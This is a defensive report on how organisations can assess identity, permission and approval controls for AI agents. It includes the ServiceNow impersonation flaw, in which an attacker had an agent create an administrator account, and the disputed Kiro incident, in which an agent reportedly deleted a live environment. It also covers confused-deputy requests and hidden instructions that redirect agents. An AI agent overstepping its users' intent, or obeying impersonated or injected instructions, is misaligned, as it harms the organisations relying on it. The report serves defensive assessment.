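Whether a control only needs adjusting or has failed can also depend on the product. The Five Eyes agencies describe a support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up, even after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Changing a setting may be enough if the company's software can check permissions at every request; otherwise, the company needs another mechanism. An assessor therefore has to know what the installed version can do, and two assessors with different knowledge of the product may reach different verdicts.

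Sometimes there is no evidence of whether a control works. A company may have a filter that is supposed to recognise sensitive text in an agent's messages, but has never tested it on any of them. The assessor should still report a gap, since a gap is a shortfall in what the evidence shows. The assessor should also say that the evidence is missing, not that the filter has failed. Otherwise, the client might replace a working filter when an afternoon of testing might have been enough.

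### Badly designed or not switched on

A control can fail because its design is wrong for agents, or because nobody is operating it as designed. To tell these apart, an assessor can ask whether the control would achieve its purpose if everyone followed the procedure and every setting were active.

In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement example, the organisation evaluates the agent's permissions only at initial deployment. Even if staff followed that procedure perfectly, the agent would still keep access it no longer needed. This is a design gap, so the organisation has to change the procedure.

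Suppose another company has a rule meant to block any agent missing from its registry. The administrators set the rule to record violations without blocking them during a trial, then forgot to turn on blocking afterward. The design is sound, so this is an operating gap. Someone has to check that the rule won't stop agents the business relies on, and then turn on blocking.

Operating gaps can be partial. A rule may be active in only one department, or an access review may have been done in January but not since. A screenshot of the settings would reveal the first problem, but the assessor needs records over a period to find the second. Auditors make a similar distinction when they report separately on whether a control is suitably designed and whether it operated over several months.

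The four-way verdict describes a control's design, so the assessor should record in a separate column whether the control is operating. Otherwise the report may list a good control that is switched off as absent, and the client may buy a replacement for something it already owns. The client may also waste effort switching on a badly designed control, which may satisfy a checklist without protecting anything.

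### What a maturity score leaves out

Many assessments summarise their findings as a maturity score, which describes how developed and consistent an organisation's controls are. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model*, for example, has four stages, from "traditional" to "optimal", in each of five areas, including identity and data. Such scores can help a board follow progress from year to year if the method stays the same, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular agent can go live.

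An assessor who rates a company from 1 to 4 might give it 4 for identity, 3 for access, 4 for data and 1 for monitoring, and report the average, 3. A second assessor could agree with all four ratings but report the lowest, 1, reasoning that an attacker will benefit from the weakest area. The average is also hard to interpret because the levels are only ranks. Moving from 1 to 2 might take a week, and moving from 3 to 4 might take a year.

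Two assessors can also disagree before they combine anything. One may count only the agents in the official inventory, while the other includes those that departments have built themselves. They may also differ on whether to accept a manager's statement that reviews take place or ask for the records. If a control works for half the agents, they have to decide whether to give it half the credit or none.

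Testing doesn't remove all of this variation. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that many methods for evaluating the security of agents are sensitive to minor changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. Two careful teams could therefore attack the same agent and get different results. Their reports should describe the attacks they tried and how often each succeeded, so that the client can see whether the teams disagree about the agent or tested different things.

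A score can fall even when no control has become worse. If a company reviews the access of all 200 of its accounts, its coverage is 100%. If it then adds 50 agents, each with its own account, and leaves them out of the review, coverage drops to 80% because only 200 of the 250 accounts are reviewed.

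## Do identity controls built for staff work for agents?

An assessment of identity controls begins with an inventory of agents, because an organisation can't work out what share of its agents it reviews until it knows how many it has. When Microsoft first released its accounts for agents in May 2025, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents were in their environment.

### Finding the agents

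An assessor can start with a registry, an organisation's central list of its agents. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* describes one that automatically adds Microsoft's own agents and those built with its Copilot Studio tool. The registry shows each agent's permissions and data sources, and marks agents whose creators have left the organisation. Agents from elsewhere may appear only after someone registers them, so an assessor needs other sources too.

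| Source | Agents it can find | Agents it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Those that Microsoft's tools or the staff have registered | Those that nobody registered |
| Sign-in logs | Those that asked the identity service for a token | Idle agents, and agents that use a fixed key |
| Application permissions | Outside tools that staff have connected to company data | AI features inside software the company already uses |
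| Network traffic | Agents on staff computers | Agents on computers without the monitoring software |
| Interviews | Agents that departments built for themselves | Agents that staff have forgotten or would rather not mention |

To find an agent's activity in Entra, an assessor has to search more than one sign-in log. An agent identity is a directory account that belongs to an agent rather than a person or an ordinary application. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, an agent identity's activity appears among the sign-ins of programs. If the agent also has a paired user account, that account's activity appears among users' non-interactive sign-ins, which happen without anyone at a keyboard.

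Application permissions reveal tools that employees have connected themselves. Okta's *AI agent discovery in ISPM* describes an employee who lets an AI productivity tool read all the company's data in Salesforce, a customer database. The employee can do this through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another without receiving the user's password, and the IT department may never know. Okta's *Shadow AI apps* describes a browser plug-in that records these OAuth permissions as staff grant them. Neither method detects an AI feature that an administrator switches on in software the company already has. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can't See*, a vendor's article, points out that these features create no new OAuth permission and leave nothing in the connection logs.

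Agents on laptops are harder to find. Microsoft finds unmanaged ones only by inspecting network traffic, which requires its network client on the device and permission to decrypt web traffic. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its device management tools would list agents running on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw.

Even within Microsoft's products, agent counts differ. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026) explains that one administration site counts agents published to channels, another counts everything built on Power Platform, including drafts, and a third counts agents made for the Teams chat service. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, stores its agents as files, so an administrator has to search every site for them. Each count is correct for what it covers. Orchestry sells a tool that combines the counts, but an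 administrator can confirm the differences without buying it.

The registry and the directory also differ. Semperis, an identity security company, notes that the registry can include agents with no agent identity, which Microsoft calls registry-only agents. An agent can also have an identity but be missing from the registry. Customers create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and Microsoft tells them to register the blueprint separately so that administrators can find the agent.

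Suppose a company's registry lists 60 agents, of which 48 have an agent identity. The directory lists 55 agent identities, because it includes seven for agents that nobody registered. An assessor then finds 20 older program accounts that behave like agents, and five agents on laptops. The company has 92 agents, although its two official lists show 60 and 55. The 32 unregistered agents may never have been approved. The company knows about the 12 registered agents that have no agent identity, but it can't apply sign-in rules that depend on one.

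Deciding which older accounts to count as agents takes judgement. Microsoft's *Inventory workload identities with agent-like behavior* suggests looking for programs that act on their own, reach sensitive resources, communicate across services and hold lasting or high-level permissions. The next step, in Microsoft's *Triage workload identities as agent candidates*, is to move each account to an agent identity, leave it under its current rules or retire it. Two assessors could easily classify the same account differently, so each should state the rule used.

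The number of agent identities in a company's directory can also rise when nobody has built a new agent. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks Microsoft's documentation with AI-written summaries, reports that in September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities. A company that compared its directory before and after the move could mistake the increase for rapid growth in its use of agents.

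### Who answers for an agent

A company knows from its personnel records when to close an employee's accounts, but agents have no such records. An agent built for a six-month project can keep running for years because no event in the company's systems marks the end of its job.

Microsoft fills this gap with sponsors and owners. Its *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says that every agent identity must have a sponsor from the moment it is created. The sponsor requests and justifies the agent's access, decides whether to renew it, and can authorise a suspension during an incident. The sponsor can't change the agent's credentials, which is the owner's job.

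A sponsor's name in the directory is weak evidence that anyone is overseeing the agent. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra makes that employee the sponsor. Simform, a software consultancy, found no documented setting for Copilot Studio that changes this default across an organisation. The person accountable for an agent may therefore be too junior to justify its access. An organisation can make a group the sponsor instead, so that the agent still has a sponsor if one person leaves, but each member may assume that another is overseeing it. An assessor can learn more by phoning a few sponsors and asking what their agents do.

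Sponsors can stop an agent but can't restart it. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) reproduces the rule from Microsoft's documentation in September 2026. If a sponsor disables an invoice agent by mistake on a Friday evening, payments may have to wait until the company can reach an owner or an administrator.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens when an agent's sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that Entra automatically transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. However, Microsoft also lists the transfer among the tasks that an administrator can add to a workflow for departing staff, and Simform concludes that the role is not transferred unless the administrator adds that task. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is notified of the transfer unless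 someone has set up those workflows, so even if the transfer is automatic, the manager could be responsible for an agent without knowing that it exists.

An assessor can check this for a particular client by listing the people who left in the past year and looking up who now sponsors their agents. The list should also include people who changed jobs within the organisation, because Microsoft describes the automatic transfer only for sponsors who leave. Someone who moves from accounts to marketing may remain the sponsor of the invoice agent.

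According to Microsoft, a disabled agent can't obtain new tokens but keeps its roles, group memberships and permissions in the directory. If an administrator accidentally re-enables it, or an attacker does, the agent regains all that access without fresh approval. Re-enabling a blueprint also restores the ability to create more agents from it.

According to Entra Diff, Microsoft is previewing a policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. An idle agent could spend a year disabled with its permissions intact. The delay makes it easier to recover an agent the company needs for an annual task, but an assessor should still ask whether the agent needs the same permissions once re-enabled.

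### Why staff sign-in checks do not carry over

An agent can't answer the phone prompt that protects an employee's account. Giving it a second stored password would add little security, because an attacker who can copy one password from a server can probably copy both.

Conditional Access also relies on the user's ability to respond. If an employee's sign-in looks suspicious, a policy can require more proof of her identity. A stand-alone agent has no user to respond, so the only response Microsoft offers in policies for agent identities is to block access. The only condition these policies can check is agent risk, the estimated likelihood that someone has compromised the agent.

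Microsoft Entra estimates an agent's risk from signals such as requests for unfamiliar resources, bursts of sign-ins and repeated failed access attempts. Unless a policy acts on that estimate, Entra can record that an agent is high-risk and still issue it tokens. Microsoft supplies ready-made policies that block high-risk agents, so an assessor should check that they are active.

Location is a less useful signal for agents than for people. When an assistant acts for a user, Microsoft checks where the user signs in, not where the agent runs. An employee in Madrid could therefore satisfy a rule that allows access only from Spain, even if the assistant's software runs on another continent. For an agent with a user account, the network check works only if the agent's machine has Microsoft's network client. An agent that runs directly in a cloud service may be unable to pass this check, as with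 device checks.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs. The SPIFFE software checks a program before issuing it a short-lived certificate. It can check which packaged copy of the software is running and which account on the machine started it, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by asking for it. A draft internet standard adds tokens that work only with a fresh signature for each request, so a thief who copies a token also needs the agent's private key to use it.

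Another standard, CIBA, lets an agent ask a user for permission even if the user's session ended hours earlier. The agent sends its request to the identity service, which prompts the user on their phone. That could suit a weekly supplier payment, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with agents that make requests far faster than people can answer them.

### One agent, two accounts

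Conditional Access applies a policy only if the policy covers the token's subject, which is the account Entra issues the token to. Administrators therefore have to know how each agent gets its access.

| How the agent gets access | Account the policy has to cover | What the policy can check | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts for a signed-in user | The user | The user's risk, sign-in and location | Allow, limit or block access, or ask for more proof |
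| It uses its own agent identity | The agent identity or its blueprint | Agent risk | Block |
| It uses a paired user account | The agent's user account | Agent risk, plus the device and network if it runs on a suitable machine | Block, or require an approved device |

Some of the options in the last row are still in preview, and Microsoft's documentation on them is inconsistent. One page lists the device requirement, but the overview gives blocking as the only option. An assessor should therefore try the setting in the client's tenant before recommending it.

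Suppose the invoice agent reads the finance system with its agent identity and receives suppliers' emails through a paired user account. The company has a policy that blocks every agent identity it has not approved, and an older policy that requires all users to pass multi-factor authentication. Neither policy protects the mailbox. The first does not apply because Microsoft treats the agent identity and the user account as separate types, and the second does not apply because Microsoft leaves agents' user accounts out of policies for "all users". If the company withdrew its approval of the agent, the agent would lose access to the finance system but could still read and send email.

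Entra allows a token request when no Conditional Access policy applies to it. Microsoft states that every token request from an agent identity or an agent's user account is "allowed by default". Conditional Access policies are if-then rules that impose a condition when a certain account asks for a certain resource, so a request that matches no rule faces no condition. The agent still needs permission to use each resource, but those permissions are then the only limit on its access.

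Microsoft also says that access is "blocked by default" when an agent tries to reach a resource outside the policy. This appears to describe an example policy written to block such access, so an assessor should not take it as evidence that a tenant with no policies is safe.

To reverse the default, Microsoft recommends a baseline policy that blocks agents unless the organisation has approved them. Administrators can label each agent with an approval status and base the policy on that label. They first run the policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, then check the sign-in logs for useful agents before enforcing it. The policy has to cover both types of account.

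The remedy may also require buying a licence. Entra Diff reports that Microsoft's documentation now lists Microsoft 365 E7 as one licence option for these policies, and Agent 365 with a cheaper licence as another. A client can find out that it has no policies for agents without buying anything, but it may need a licence to write one. If it decides against the licence, it can still reduce the agents' permissions.

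Even a complete set of Conditional Access policies has limits. Entra evaluates the policies when an agent requests a token, which usually happens when the old token expires or after a serious event such as a change in risk. An agent may therefore keep using its existing token after an administrator blocks the agent. The policies also do not cover resources that Entra does not protect, or an agent that signs in to a service with its own key.

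### Agents that anyone can reach

Identity controls need to cover the people who use an agent as well as the agent's own sign-in. If an agent accepts questions from anyone who has its web address, a stranger can use its permissions to search company data. Microsoft lists several ways an attacker might find the address, such as a leaked link to a Copilot Studio agent.

Microsoft's scan has to use 30 days of sign-in records to infer whether an agent requires sign-in, because the system that hosts the agent enforces that rule and the directory doesn't show the setting. The strongest evidence is a record of the agent obtaining a token on behalf of a real user. A record of a user signing in to the agent's blueprint also counts. If the scan finds neither, it reports only that it can't confirm the requirement.

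A scan for user records in Entra can give the same result for an agent that requires sign-in and one that doesn't. For example, suppose an agent that requires sign-in answers tax questions every April. A scan in October finds no records because nobody has used it for months. An agent on the company's public website that requires no sign-in also leaves no record of its users, however busy it is. If the company treats the missing records as a failure, it may waste time repairing the tax agent, but if it ignores them, it may leave the public agent open to everyone.

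An agent can pass a sign-in check on one route while another route is open. Suppose staff reach an agent through Teams, where they are already signed in, but its creator has also published an open web link for testing. The Teams records would show that users sign in, even though anyone with the link could use the agent without doing so. For any agent with access to confidential data, the assessor should ask the owner for a list of every route to the agent, then try each one from a browser where nobody is signed in.

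### Shared keys and borrowed accounts

Many of these controls do nothing if an agent signs in with a key that it shares with other programs. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a service accepts from whoever presents it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes such keys as a prime target for state-sponsored thieves because the keys give lasting and often broad access. If five agents share a key, the service can't identify which one deleted a record, and the company can't cut off one agent without interrupting the other four.

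Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that shared keys are common, and they trace the practice to OAuth, which was designed for cases where a person approves access at the time and one program then contacts one service. An agent may act long after a person has approved its access, and may call several services in turn. Developers who use OAuth without adapting it tend either to let the agent reuse the employee's token or to give it a broad, permanent key.

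Agents can also use an employee's access without being given a password. One risk Orchestry looks for is an agent that connects to data with its creator's credentials. If a finance manager builds an agent this way and shares it with the whole company, an intern who asks it a question is in effect searching with the finance manager's permissions. If the manager later leaves the company, closing the account may break the agent, but keeping it open leaves a former employee with a working login.

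One remedy is a token vault, which holds the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them. When the agent needs a service, the vault either makes the call itself or issues a token for that one use. An attacker who copied the agent's files would find no reusable key, and an administrator could cut off a single agent by cancelling its reference. To find where a vault is needed, an assessor can ask how many programs use each key, when someone last changed it and whose account each connection uses.

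### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow's software, which many large companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work, became public in January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, discovered the flaw.

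ServiceNow lets outside programs such as the chat service Slack pass messages to its chatbot. The outside program identifies itself with a stored secret, and ServiceNow works out which employee sent the message. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it gave every customer the same secret, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system where the connection was active. The new connections also matched senders to employees by email address alone. An attacker who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator, without a password or a phone prompt.

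AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly minor risk on its own, partly because the attacker could not see the replies. The AI agents made it much worse. Costello found that messages sent this way could start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one the customer had never deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow had given customers an example agent that could create records anywhere in the database. In a demonstration, Costello had this agent create an account and make it an administrator, then took over the account with an ordinary password reset.

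The agent stopped to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see the requests, but he could send approval anyway, and ServiceNow accepted it because it appeared to come from the administrator. A human approval step offers little protection if the attacker can impersonate the approver.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and says that ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the secrets and removing the example agent. MITRE confirms that ServiceNow updated its hosted systems in October. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install the update. AppOmni says that ServiceNow emailed customers on 30 October, but eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* dates the broader notice to January. AppOmni's list of affected versions begins at 5.0.24 and the official list at 5.0.26. A customer with a version that only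 AppOmni lists should assume that it needs the fix.

ServiceNow said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, and CISA's note in the official entry also recorded no exploitation. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out exploitation. Costello said in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* that conversation logs do not show whether someone has impersonated the user, although an unfamiliar network address in other logs might reveal the attacker.

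An assessment of staff sign-in could easily have missed this problem, because the attack bypassed the staff sign-in page. A company that required multi-factor authentication from every employee might have received a perfect score and still been vulnerable. An assessor therefore has to list every way of sending instructions to an agent and check what proof of identity each one requires.

AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when an outside account is linked to an employee's. It warns that changing the setting is not enough unless the script that links the accounts performs the check. It also advises customers to review new agents before release and disable unused ones, because Costello's method worked on any active agent.

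### Staff rules or new standards?

The ServiceNow flaw is relevant to a wider disagreement about whether organisations should manage agents' identities much as they manage staff identities, or treat agents as a new class that needs its own standards.

Kurtz and Krawiecka blame the current disorder mainly on organisations' failure to extend to machines the accountability they already apply to people. But they think the rules for ordinary staff are too lax for agents, and want controls at least as strict as those for administrators, including access that an agent receives for one task and loses when the task ends.

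Semperis shows that agent identities in Microsoft Entra are a specialised form of the account Entra already used for programs. Administrators can therefore manage agents with familiar tools for permissions, groups and logs.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents "cannot be derived by relaxing or extending" those for humans. A person has one lasting body, with fingerprints that a system can check. A company can copy an agent a thousand times or rewrite its instructions overnight, and the same input can produce different actions. An agent also has no legal standing, so responsibility has to be traced to a person or an organisation. Their review covers about 80 sources, including vendors' white papers, and rates how well existing documents meet these needs.

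| Document | Purpose | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and related standards | Identify a running program | Ready to use, but does not decide what the program may do |
| OAuth 2.0 | Let one service act for a user in another | Partial, because it handles one handover but not a chain |
| SAML | Sign people in to services through a browser | Fails for agents |
| Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Combine existing standards for agents | Partial, with its security section unwritten |
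| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Set out the questions | Sound direction, but no instructions |

These verdicts support a narrower conclusion than the one Otsuka and colleagues draw. The most mature entry, SPIFFE, is an existing standard for identifying programs. They report that the payments company Block already uses it, together with OAuth, for agents in production. A system designed for people using browsers suits agents poorly, but organisations have long had other ways to identify software.

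Otsuka and colleagues also object that proving an agent's identity does not show what it will do next. The same is true of employees, which is why companies use permissions and monitoring as well as passwords. The problem is more serious for agents because an attacker can redirect one with a hidden instruction, but a better identity standard would not prevent that.

The case against relying on staff identity controls is strongest for chains of agents. If a user's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the request back to the user. The services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so they can't automatically check that each agent received less access than the one before. A company can't solve this by improving its own administration when the third agent belongs to a supplier.

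The ServiceNow flaw, by contrast, could have been prevented with ordinary precautions and no new standard. With a different secret for each customer, an attacker could not have used the same one against all of them, and AppOmni says that multi-factor authentication at the linking step would have stopped the attack.

Extending existing controls is therefore better for assistants and stand-alone agents within one organisation, provided the organisation replaces the checks that need a person at a keyboard. For chains that cross company boundaries, an assessor should report a gap that no available standard fully closes. The client can limit such agents to a single handover, which OAuth can already represent, and postpone designs that need a longer chain.

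## Do permissions designed for staff give agents too much access?

Identity controls establish which account an agent is using, and that account's permissions determine what the agent can read or change. An agent can use the permissions of the person it is working for, its own permissions, or those of the person who built it.

### Whose rights the data service checks

Suppose an intern asks an agent what the finance director earns. The answer is in a payroll file that the intern isn't allowed to open.

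If the agent has delegated access, the intern signs in to a chat application, which obtains a token for her and passes it to the agent. The agent sends that token and proof of its own identity to the identity service, which returns a new token for the payroll service. The payroll service checks the intern's rights and refuses the request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added this kind of token exchange to its agent platform in April 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), the new token gives less access than the original.

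The agent also needs permission to act for users in the payroll service. Users often grant applications such permissions themselves on a consent screen. Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft's agent identities can't use these screens, so an administrator has to approve the permission in advance on the agent's blueprint. This means staff don't have to make a decision they may not understand, but an administrator's mistake affects everyone who uses the agent.

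If the agent uses its own permissions, the payroll service does not check the intern's. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes how the agent exchanges an intermediate token for one that works with the data service. Entra issues this token to the agent alone. If an administrator has let the agent read every personnel file, the payroll service will give it the salary, and only the agent's code or instructions can stop it from showing the salary to the intern.

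If an agent requests a salary record using the credentials of the personnel manager who built it, the payroll service checks the manager's permissions, returns the record and logs that the manager opened it. The agent's own account may have no excessive permissions, so an assessor who inspects only that account would find nothing wrong.

### One agent, many users

Giving an agent its own permissions is convenient when it serves many people. But if it serves 500 employees, five of whom work in personnel, it needs access to personnel files to help those five. The other 495 can then ask it for the same files. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy", because someone with less authority than the program can make it use its authority for them.

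Telling the agent to refuse such questions is a weak remedy. It may follow the instruction nearly every time, but a user can keep rephrasing the question, and the data service will let the agent read the file no matter who is asking.

A stronger design passes the user's access rights along with each request. In an example from AWS, the agent receives a token that binds its identity to the user's. It queries a database with credentials limited to that user, so the database can block access to anyone else's records. For internal documents, however, the agent searches under its own role and applies a filter. The filter works only if the documents are labeled correctly and the program uses the correct labels, so document search deserves closer testing.

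An assessor can test any shared agent by signing in as a junior employee and asking it for a document that only senior staff can open. The test is worth repeating after a senior employee has asked for the same document, in case the agent has kept the answer in its memory.

### Why a job role is too broad for a task

Delegated access limits an agent to its user's permissions, but these can still exceed what the task needs. Most companies use role-based access, which gives people permissions according to their job. Each role has to cover everything the job might involve, including year-end accounts and work for absent colleagues. A clerk's role might include 40 permissions, most of which she doesn't use on an ordinary day. Matching an invoice with an order might need only three, but an assistant with all 40 can also make mistakes with the other 37.

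*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for an agent having all of its user's permissions, which are often already excessive. Valente and Zalewski work in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

An assessor can estimate the excess by comparing the permissions an account holds with those it has used over several months. AWS's published review criteria for agents include findings on unused access. The client shouldn't remove every unused permission automatically, because a three-month sample could easily miss permissions needed only for year-end accounting.

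An agent's record of actions can also show which actions to restrict. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, so its team can restrict the other 3.1% without slowing most of its work. An agent that pays invoices would probably have a lower share of reads. Somarouthu regards reads as safe and reversible, which is reasonable for fault logs but not for payroll, since nobody can undo the disclosure of a salary.

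Companies can limit an agent to some of a person's permissions without building a separate set. For some of its services, AWS lets customers apply different rules to the same request depending on whether it comes from an agent or directly from a developer. A developer could still delete a database, for example, while an agent working under the same account could only read it.

### What assessors inspect

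Assessors first look for broad permissions on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs use a service. For example, a permission might let an agent read every mailbox in the company when it needs only the one that receives invoices.

Microsoft Entra prevents agents from holding some powerful permissions, but Compass Security (2026) found that the restrictions are narrow. Compass tried to give agent identities 1,041 permissions across 79 services, and Entra blocked 97. Compass classed six of the 944 allowed permissions as dangerous, and some allowed permissions had effects similar to blocked ones. Most of the 944 may be harmless, but an assessor can't assume a permission is safe just because Entra allows it.

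Microsoft warns that permissions an administrator grants directly to an agent have no built-in expiry date, approver or review schedule.

Permissions from a blueprint are harder to find. An administrator can approve a permission once on the blueprint, and every existing or future agent created from it can inherit that permission. Microsoft says inherited permissions do not appear on the agent's page in the administration site. They are visible only in the token the agent receives when it runs. A company could have 200 agents that can read the staff directory but whose pages list no permissions.

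To find an agent's real access, the assessor has to combine its direct permissions with those on its blueprint, or examine a token. One blueprint setting lets agents inherit every permission an administrator approves for a service, including those approved later. Microsoft suggests turning inheritance off for privileged agents so that each installation needs a new decision.

A blueprint also concentrates risk because it holds the credentials for all its agents. Datadog Security Labs warns that one compromised blueprint can expose more identities than a compromised application would under Entra's older model.

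Microsoft's main remedy for permanent permissions is the access package, a bundle of permissions that an agent receives for a limited time. The agent, its sponsor or an administrator can start the process. The organisation can require up to three stages of approval and set an expiry date. Before that date, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. This is a sensible default because it removes permissions from forgotten agents over time, but it may also stop a useful agent from working while its sponsor is away.

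According to Microsoft, access packages for agents can contain group memberships, directory roles and API permissions. They can't contain roles in SAP, a widely used business system, or site roles in SharePoint. A company therefore needs another way to make an invoice agent's access to SAP expire.

Having an access package is also weak evidence that agents use it. One of Microsoft's automated checks looks for at least one access package policy that covers all agents, but a company could satisfy that part of the check and still grant every permission directly. The assessor should trace a few important permissions back to an approved request, then judge whether the package is narrow enough. A 30-day limit on a package, for example, doesn't reduce the number of mailboxes an agent can open during those 30 days.

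### How well people review an agent's requests

Many organisations try to contain excess access by having a person approve an agent's actions. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

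Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants, or 13.6%, refused it. Participants caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

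Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default in place of the prompts. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But even if real developers rejected three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control much of a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An assessor should therefore look at users' settings as well as the product's default.

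People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, because a user might reject a plan that is safe but badly designed, but it still suggests that a company will get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, more meaningful questions.

Having someone click "approve" for every action should count as a weak control until the client can show otherwise. Useful evidence includes how many requests each reviewer receives, how long they spend on each and how many they refuse. The client can also test reviewers with a harmless request that a careful reviewer should reject. For an invoice agent, the client could allow routine payments that match an order and have a person review only large payments and changes to a supplier's bank details. The reviewer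 should see the original invoice and order as well as the agent's summary.

Automated review also makes mistakes. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August, the company still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

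AWS is trying to replace some approvals with mathematical proof. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that the company released a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December. Customers set rules for an agent, and Greenlight uses formal logic to prove that the agent will follow them, even in situations nobody has tested. The proof is only as useful as the rules, since an agent could obey a $10,000 payment limit and still pay a fraudulent $9,000 invoice.

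### When one agent does both halves of a job

Many companies also use approval to separate duties. If one agent both prepares and releases a payment, the company loses the second check. Dividing the work between two agents may not restore it. In Entra, two agents from the same blueprint depend on the same credentials, so anyone who stole those credentials could act as both. The agents should have separate blueprints, preferably with different owners. They should also check different evidence, since if one agent accepts a forged invoice, the other may well accept it too.

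An agent can also let an employee carry out a step that the company meant to keep from her. Suppose a clerk can add suppliers but can't pay them. If she can instruct an agent that has its own permission to make payments, she controls both steps, although a review of her account alone would find no conflict. The assessor therefore has to consider each employee's permissions together with those of the agents she can instruct.

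Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* says access packages can include checks on separation of duties. Those checks may miss permissions that an agent received in another way. An assessor should confirm that the sponsor who requests a package for an agent doesn't also approve it.

### The Kiro incident

Software teams separate duties by having one engineer make a change and another approve it. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had skipped the second engineer's approval when they let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter said this caused a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI.

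| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A misconfigured role caused the interruption, and AI was involved by coincidence |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to examine their costs | An "extremely limited event" affecting one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
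| What access did Kiro have? | Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who approved the change? | The engineers did not require a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Was there another incident? | An earlier outage involved a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

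The dispute over a second incident is partly about where it happened. According to the Financial Times, Amazon said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". After the rebuttal, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the main incident are compatible on the points that matter most to an assessor: an engineer's role gave too much access, and the agent could use that role. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program could have caused the same damage with the same permissions. But Kiro's choice may still have mattered, because an engineer working by hand might not have deleted the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It is also unclear whether the engineer saw a prompt from Kiro and approved it.

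Amazon responded by training staff and requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by agents. A second AI agent, or a colleague who routinely clicks "approve", would provide much less protection than an engineer who reads the change. Narrower permissions for Kiro would have helped even if a reviewer had missed the problem.

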